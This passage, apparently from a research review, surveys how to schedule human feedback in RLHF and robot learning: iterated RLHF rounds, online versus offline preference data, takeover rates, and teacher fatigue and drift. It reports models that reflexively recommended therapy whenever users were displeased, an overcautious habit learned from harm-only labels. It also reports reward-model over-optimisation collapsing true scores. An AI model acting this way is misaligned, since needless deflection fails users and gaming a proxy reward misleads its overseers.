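
Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the benefit of fresh labels. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the constants from the example and a total distance of 20, each additional round adds less than the one before.

| Rounds | True score | Gain from the last round |
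|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 1.7 |

But the gains shrink only because the total distance is fixed. If each round continued to its own peak, the same formula would add 3.1 every time. That can't go on forever, since a model eventually has little left to improve. The formula also assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, so each round would need its own supply of labels, and four rounds could require four times as many labels as one.

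In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, a programmed teacher with seven billion parameters compared pairs of the latest model's replies to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, then trained the language model for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

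After one round, the true score collapsed when the model moved far from its starting point, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. After four rounds, each restarting the language model from its initial version, the score stayed positive even at large distances. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Part of the improvement came from having more labels. Training the reward model on all the labels so far, 4,000 by the last round, worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also did much better in round four than in round one, which suggests that fresh labels help even when the total number doesn't grow. A mixture of old and new labels totaling 1,000 did slightly better than the latest 1,000 alone, so the old labels were still somewhat useful.

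The experiment never has the teacher give all 4,000 labels in the first round, so it can't show whether four small batches work better than one large one. The first batch may also have been too small to test the one-round design fairly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues also found that new labels may not fix a model that has already gone wrong. When each round continued from the latest language model instead of restarting, the model over-optimised again in round two, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Averaging the parameters of the newer and older versions helped many runs recover gradually, but not the worst ones. A designer who plans to correct mistakes in later rounds should therefore keep the initial model in case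 training needs to restart from it.

### Old and new replies at equal cost

The best test with people comes from Bai and colleagues. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another, with the same settings, on the same number drawn equally from all three sets. Teachers clearly preferred the second model, so comparisons of newer replies can improve a model more than the same number of comparisons of old ones.

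The two datasets were the same size, but one took more labels to produce. The third set contains replies from models trained with far more than 44,000 labels, so a team with a total budget of 44,000 labels could not have collected it. The researchers also think their teachers' work probably improved over time, which would favour the mixed dataset. The earlier summarisation test did give both designs the same total budget, but its result may be partly chance.

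Most recent comparisons use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or similar methods, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In online training, the model keeps writing new replies for labelling, while offline training uses a fixed set of pairs. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that online training produced better replies, but offline training made models better at telling good replies from bad. Larger models did not close the gap. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), online and mixed methods also clearly beat offline ones. The paper's own method did better still with fewer new replies, because it requested them only where it predicted they would help.

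There are exceptions. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO raised a model's score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 within 200 steps, and the gain lasted. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score and varied more. A reward model chose the preferred replies, so the result may reflect errors a person would not make. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that the better source of replies to label depends on the task. Labels on the model's own replies helped most in mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, while labels on other models' replies helped more in creative writing and personal recommendations, where people may disagree. This is perhaps because a model's own replies are too alike to show it a different style. The paper proposes mixing the two.

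### Should later batches be smaller?

Extra labels of the same kind also bring smaller and smaller gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of replies from one fixed model, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest true score that M comparisons could support closely followed

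$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where a and b are constants. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the square root by 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by 0.37. The second step takes 54,000 more labels and brings a smaller gain than the first step did with 5,400.

The same theory suggests that the safe KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of M. Ignoring constants, 500 times as many labels let the model move about twice as far, so a very large first batch seems an inefficient use of labels. However, the theory assumes that the designer picks the pairs without using earlier answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Their results therefore don't show how much the same labels would achieve in later rounds.

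If each round also adds less than the previous one, a designer has some reason to shrink later batches or to stop after three or four rounds. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow, since every round needs new replies, new labels and two new training runs.

But we would also expect smaller gains per round if each label carries less information. A designer might then need larger batches just to keep making progress. Wolf and colleagues also gave their learner the same kinds of instruction in every round, while real projects often make the task harder. For *Llama 2*, Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations in later batches. Labels on short exchanges may be of little use for learning where a long conversation goes wrong, so making the task harder partly restarts the schedule.

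Some failures require asking teachers a different question rather than collecting more labels. Bai and colleagues had teachers try to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The labels had taught the models what to avoid, but hardly anything about how to answer a harmful request thoughtfully, and more labels of that kind would have taught the same thing. The team partly fixed the problem by training the models on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask teachers for the best reply in future.

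The evidence for shrinking gains is therefore good when the task and the question stay the same. None of these studies compared batches of decreasing, constant and increasing size with the same total number of labels, so choosing between them is still partly a guess. A reasonable plan would be to collect a first batch large enough to train a usable reward model, then a few smaller ones on the newest model's replies, and to keep some of the budget for new tasks and unexpected failures.

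### Dividing the work between people and models

Laboratories can also save human time by having models do some of the work. In the 2022 project at Anthropic, people held the conversations and made the comparisons, but a language model wrote most of the prompts for reinforcement learning (369,000, compared with 137,000 from the conversations). The learner improved about equally fast on both kinds of prompt.

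In much recent research, models also make the comparisons. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) replaces expensive human judgements with a small preference model, and relabels an existing dataset with it so that old and new pairs reflect the same preferences. Labels from such a model cost little, so a designer could collect new ones in every round.

However, a judge that learned from human labels is itself a reward model, and it can be wrong about replies unlike those it learned from. The experiments with programmed teachers can't reveal this problem because they treat the judge's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves don't measure the difference between what the labels reward and what people want. A laboratory that uses a model as the judge therefore still has to schedule human labels, but it can use them to check the judge. If people check it only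 on the first model's replies, they won't find the mistakes it makes on later models' replies.

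## What human teachers do over a training run

Most of the teachers in the experiments so far were programs, which don't tire and give as much feedback as the schedule requires. People who can choose how much feedback to give tend to give less as training goes on, perhaps because the learner needs less help or perhaps because they are tired. A designer can safely plan fewer requests for later if the learner needs less help. But if the teacher is tired, the learner may be missing feedback it still needs, and a schedule that copies the decline would make the shortage permanent.

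### Takeovers on real robots

Many systems that learn from takeovers build on HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024. A robot practises on the real task, and an operator with a hand controller can take over at any moment. The learner trains on both the operator's actions and the robot's own experience. Researchers who compare newer methods with HIL-SERL often give a single average takeover rate for each task, which doesn't show whether the rate fell during training. In the tests of *UniIntervene*, for example, HIL-SERL's rate ranged from 28.7 per cent of steps for picking up an eggplant to 49.8 per cent for folding a towel.

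*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot's performance at the beginning and end of training. The robot has two arms on a wheeled base and starts with a policy that copies human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then adds small corrections to that policy's actions. The robot's success rate at putting bread on a plate rose from 50 to 95 per cent in 25 minutes of practice, and its success rate at sweeping up litter rose from 45 to 90 per cent in 30 minutes. Its score on a longer task, fetching bread from one table and placing it on another, rose only from 22.5 to 40 per cent, partly because its wheels tended to stick.

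One trained operator supervised every run and took over when a failure was close but still avoidable, such as when the gripper began to release the bread beside the plate. The operator controlled roughly 15 to 20 per cent of steps early in training and 0 to 3 per cent near the end.

Tiredness probably explains little of this. The runs were short, and the same operator supervised other versions of the learner for the same length of time, without knowing which version was running. Gong and colleagues report that their full method needed fewer takeovers than the alternatives. If the operator had just been tiring, takeovers should have fallen about equally in all the runs. But there was only one operator, and the team did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

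The takeover rate also leaves out the help that people gave before the run. They recorded between 80 and 200 demonstrations per task for the starting policy. The team then stored another 500 to 600 steps from successful attempts, in which the operator took over where necessary. Counting this preparation would make the decline in human effort look even steeper.

### Were the early takeovers worth more?

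The falling rate is good evidence that the robot improved. But an operator who steps in when a failure is approaching will take over less often as failures become rarer, whatever the reason. The rate would fall even if the robot learned only from its own practice and not from the corrections.

The rate also doesn't measure how much the learner gained from each takeover. Suppose the first 100 takeovers raise a robot's success rate from 50 to 90 per cent, and the last five raise it from 90 to 95. On average, the early takeovers add 0.4 percentage points each and the late ones add one point.

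To find out when takeovers help most, an experimenter would have to vary their timing while keeping the amount of correction the same. One way would be to let the operator take over freely throughout training, so that they could still prevent accidents, but train the learner on only 200 of the human-controlled steps. In one set of runs, all 200 would come from the first half of training. In another they would all come from the second half, and in a third, 100 would come from each. The experimenter would then test the learners without an operator to see which performed best.

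This experiment would measure the value of corrections as training data, but not the value of the rescue itself, which can carry the robot into situations it would not otherwise have reached. It would also need many runs and long tests. Gong and colleagues tested each learner in 20 attempts, so success rates of 95 and 85 per cent differ by only two attempts.

### When people step in, and how good their corrections are

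*Q-OIL* looks more closely at how people choose when to take over. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs. For each task, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and used its value estimates to judge the behaviour of the robot and the people.

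When participants took over, the robot's progress over a longer stretch had typically stalled or reversed. By the reference values, its latest action was about as good as when they left it alone, so they were not mainly reacting to single bad actions. A rule that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a threshold caught 61 per cent of the interventions in held-out data, compared with 45 per cent for a rule that looks for bad actions.

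Still, only 17.5 per cent of the stalls flagged by the progress rule matched an intervention, about twice the 8.4 per cent for random guesses. The instructions may also have shaped the result, since participants first learned to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

The teachers' corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher reference value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, so some people improved on the robot's action only about half the time. *Q-OIL* also divides the expected number of steps to the goal after an action by the number after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for full demonstrations. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

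These figures may understate how well the participants did. The reference policy follows one good way to do the task, and a person may be following another. If the policy grasps an object from the right, a sensible approach from the left can look like a detour. Takeovers also begin when the robot is already in trouble, rather than from a normal starting position as demonstrations do.

The learner may also settle on a different solution from the teacher's. Where people had taken over, the fully trained policy usually selected other actions, with values at least as high. An early correction can therefore steer the learner towards a solution that it later abandons. This is a reason not to give early takeovers a permanent influence, although they may still have helped the learner find its first successes.

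In *Q-OIL*, the human teachers' influence fades without a preset schedule. The method adds a small bonus to the reward for human-controlled steps, which encourages the learner to explore similar actions. The learner trains on random samples of all the steps it has stored, so the bonus matters less as people take control less often. If people control 400 of the first 2,000 steps and none of the next 8,000, the human share of the samples falls from 20 to 4 per cent.

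People also gave fewer corrections when the learner made better use of them. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The supervisor took over 17 times with *Q-OIL* and 36 times with a method that combined reinforcement learning with direct imitation of the corrections. The robot trained with *Q-OIL* completed the task in half of its test attempts, and the robot trained with the other method completed it in none. Takeovers in these runs evidently depended on how well the learner was doing, as they did in Gong and colleagues' experiment.

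In the same study, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The methods ranked in the same order of success when a script replaced the people and stepped in when progress stalled, but in different orders when scripts stepped in at random or after bad actions. An experiment on the timing of takeovers could therefore give misleading results if its programmed teacher steps in at moments when a person would not. With a realistic script, researchers could carry out the many runs that such an experiment needs.

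### Praise that fades

A teacher who gives praise and criticism can stop giving feedback more easily than an operator who has to prevent a crash. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room from the feedback of many users. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, Isbell's team reported difficulties because the feedback diminished. The reason is hard to identify in a chat room, since the users may have been content with Cobot, bored with it or busy talking to each other.

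MacGlashan and colleagues give two possible reasons why teachers taper their feedback. Teachers may get tired, or they may judge behaviour against what the learner already does, so that a good action earns less praise once it is routine. In their virtual-dog experiment, groups rated the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. All the groups gave these ratings at the start of the third round, after teaching for about the same length of time, so tiredness can't explain the difference between them.

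However, the interface asked for a response after every step, on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. So the result covers the sign and strength of feedback, but doesn't show how often people would have given it unprompted. The paper also doesn't report how many people took part.

The average ratings only partly fit the advantage formula. If a dog has always behaved passably, another passable step has an advantage of zero and should get a neutral response, but participants rated it clearly below zero. They may have expected the dog to improve by the third round, just as the robot supervisors lost patience when progress stalled. If so, teachers compare the learner with the progress they hope for as well as with its past behaviour, and they may criticise it more over time if it stays at the same level.

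Gradually praising less saves the teacher work and removes the need for a sharp break between training and use, but the learner has to interpret the change correctly. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback, and even weak praise makes an action more likely. TAMER treats each piece of feedback as an example of how good the action is. Suppose a rapid burst of four rewards teaches a robot that staying still is worth 4, while moving forward is worth 2. If the teacher later rewards it only once for staying still, TAMER lowers its estimate for staying still toward 1. If the estimate falls below 2, the robot will move forward, even though the teacher praised it for staying still.

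MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball. One of the researchers then used COACH to teach the same robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time to test them. This trainer deliberately gave less praise over time, so the demonstration shows that COACH can handle fading praise, but not that ordinary users would teach this way.

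### Can a misbehaving learner bring feedback back?

If teachers stop giving feedback because the learner seems to be doing well, they should start again when it behaves badly. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested this in *How humans teach agents* with university students who taught a TAMER learner to play Tetris. The students pressed one key to reward the placement of a piece and another to punish it.

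In their first experiment, 27 students knew they were teaching, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to cut back their feedback sharply once the learner played reasonably well, whereas people rating a recording would have no such reason to stop. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their learners played, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. The instructions may have hidden an effect, because students were told to press a key if the learner had made a good or bad move, and they responded very often. For the next experiment, the researchers told students to reward or punish the learner only if they felt it was necessary.

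The second experiment had three groups. For 19 students, the learner always chose the move that it considered best. For 30 others, it played worse when they gave less feedback. The software measured their recent feedback as

$$f = \frac{a}{b}, \qquad a \leftarrow 0.2\,a + x, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.2\,b + 1$$

where x is 1 if the student responded to the latest move and 0 if not. After a long unbroken series of responses, a and b are both 1.25 and f is 1. If the student then skips one move, a falls to 0.25 and f to 0.2. After a second skipped move, f is 0.04. The learner therefore began to misbehave almost as soon as the student paused.

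In the third group, also of 30, the learner misbehaved just as much, but at moments copied from another student's run. The researchers could then compare misbehaviour triggered by the student's own silence with misbehaviour unrelated to it.

Across all 79 students, feedback rates did not differ significantly. Many of the learners never played well enough for a deliberately bad move to stand out. In the ninth regular test, 23 of them cleared at most one row per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. Knox and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the successful teachers. Among these, the ten whose learners responded to silence gave more feedback than the 16 whose learners always played their best, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1).

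This is weak evidence that silent teachers still had attention to spare, because it comes from a small group that the researchers selected by results. The extra feedback also didn't help the learners. In the full sample, learners that always played their best ended up significantly better than those that misbehaved. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves teaches the learner to distinguish mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to distinguish among the best few. Frustrated teachers may also have given worse feedback. A designer who wants more feedback late in training should probably ask for it rather than make the learner fail.

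### The same clips, judged twice

Unlike MacGlashan and colleagues, who changed the learner's behaviour and kept the teaching time about the same, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, kept the behaviour the same and varied the teaching time. They asked 90 online workers to judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. They did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The session took about half an hour on average.

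Workers who chose between "good" and "bad" gave a clip the same label both times in 76.3 per cent of cases. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number in 25.2 per cent of cases and came within two points in 77.7 per cent. If every worker made random slips at a constant rate, agreement of 76.3 per cent would mean that about 14 per cent of the labels were slips. *B-Pref* includes a script that simulates an unreliable teacher by flipping one answer in ten. By the same calculation, the script would give the same answer both times in 82 per cent of cases, so the workers were less consistent than the script even though their task was very simple.

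The workers' average ratings also changed, so random slips don't explain everything. The average moved by more than about 5 per cent of the scale for 74 of the 90 workers, rising for 48 and falling for 26. The robot can't have caused this, since the clips were the same. But the experiment doesn't show whether the workers were tired, had become used to the robot or had changed their minds about what counts as good. For example, a worker's average would rise if they became more generous, but also if they got bored and kept clicking "good".

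This kind of drift could distort a reward model that learns from ratings. If a teacher grows more generous, a mediocre clip late in training may get the score that a good one got earlier, and the model may treat the two as equally good. Preference labels are less vulnerable because the teacher judges both clips at the same time. Designers can check for drift with little extra work by repeating some old clips in each session. Ten repeats in a session of 100 would take up a tenth of the teacher's time.

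### Workload and tiredness

Researchers often assume that labelling tires people, but they seldom measure whether it does. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that teachers who give thousands of preference labels may become tired and make more errors. They therefore trained a program on the first labels and let it predict some of the later ones, which reduced the labels needed by up to 30 per cent. But a script supplied the original labels, so the experiment can't show whether tired people make more errors, or whether replacing them with a program once they tire would help.

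In the workload survey in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people gave 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, here on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Their average workload was 2.05.

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 |
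| Feeling insecure | 1.29 |
| Feeling successful (higher is better) | 4.86 |

The overall workload score matches the average of the six answers if the success score is reversed, from 4.86 to 3.14. So participants' doubts about how well they had done added more to the reported workload than mental demand did. People who rate clips rarely find out whether they have helped, so seeing the learner improve between sessions might encourage them.

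A low score after 100 or 200 ratings doesn't mean that 1,000 would be easy. At the 14 ratings a minute reported in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, 100 ratings take about seven minutes. The participants answered the survey only once, after they had finished, so their answers don't show whether the work became harder as they went on. They also rated a fixed set of clips, so they never had to watch a learner that made no progress.

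A direct test of tiredness would vary the teacher's tiredness and the learner's skill separately. Some teachers would start fresh and others after two hours of work, and each would supervise both an untrained and a trained learner. Suppose fresh teachers take over in 20 per cent of the untrained learner's steps and 4 per cent of the trained learner's, while tired teachers take over in 18 and 2 per cent. Most of the fall in takeovers during training would then come from the learner's progress. If tired teachers instead took over in only 8 per cent of the untrained learner's steps, a designer would have good reason to bring in a second teacher or plan shorter sessions.

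Existing evidence suggests that the learner's progress is the main cause of changes in the teacher's feedback when sessions last less than an hour and the teacher is watching a robot that can visibly fail. There is much less evidence about long labelling jobs, where the teacher's standards can drift and lapses in attention have no obvious effect.

### Handing over to a learned stand-in

If a teacher can give only a short session, a program can learn to imitate the teacher's feedback and keep giving it afterwards. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tried this in *GUIDE* with 50 adults with no previous training in the method or the tasks. Each person watched a learner play and moved a mouse pointer over a scale to show how well it was doing. The software shifted these scores by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the reward from the game. Meanwhile, a network learned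 to predict the person's score from the learner's situation and action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network gave the scores for another ten.

In bowling, the simplest of the three games, the method did only slightly better than the same learner without human feedback. In the other two, finding a treasure in a maze and catching a moving opponent, its success rate was up to 30 per cent higher, and it reached the unaided learner's final level in half the time. Ten minutes of feedback from untrained people can therefore make a clear difference when rewards are rare.

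Some of the benefit seems to have come early. In the treasure game, learners with human feedback explored the maze faster during the first ten minutes, but the unaided learners later caught up in exploration. This fits the idea that a teacher is most useful when a learner does not yet know where to look. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of human feedback because it used only the 15 people with the highest scores on a set of mental tests, such as rotating shapes in the mind, and people with higher scores generally trained better learners. The strength of this link is unclear because the paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and such a coefficient can't exceed 1.

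It is also hard to tell how much the simulated teacher contributed. Zhang, Ji and colleagues show that it made some sensible predictions on new attempts, but they had no group in which the person stayed for the second ten minutes or in which the feedback stopped. The learner received the game's own reward throughout, so it might have kept improving without the simulated teacher.

Another problem is that the simulated teacher always gives the same score to the same action in the same situation, although the virtual-dog experiment showed that real teachers do not. If a person praises a beginner for reaching the treasure by a roundabout route, the network may keep predicting praise for that route after the learner has found a shorter one. This probably does little harm in the treasure game, because each step gives a reward of −1 and the treasure a reward of 10 whatever the network predicts.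 A learner that depended on human judgement alone would lack the protection of these fixed rewards, much like the Atari players that Ibarz and colleagues trained on frozen reward models.

Saunders and colleagues used a similar handover for safety in 2017. A person watched a learner play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions, and a classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. This worked better in some games than in others.

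Errors by a stand-in for the person matter more here, because each missed block is a catastrophe. Suppose the learner attempts a catastrophic action once in every 1,000 steps. A person who watches 100,000 steps will give the classifier about 100 examples of actions to block. If the attempts continue at the same rate for another million steps and the classifier misses one in 50, it will allow 20 catastrophes. Many of these are likely to happen in situations the learner first reached after the person left. A designer could reduce the risk by calling the person back whenever the learner reaches a new part of the game.
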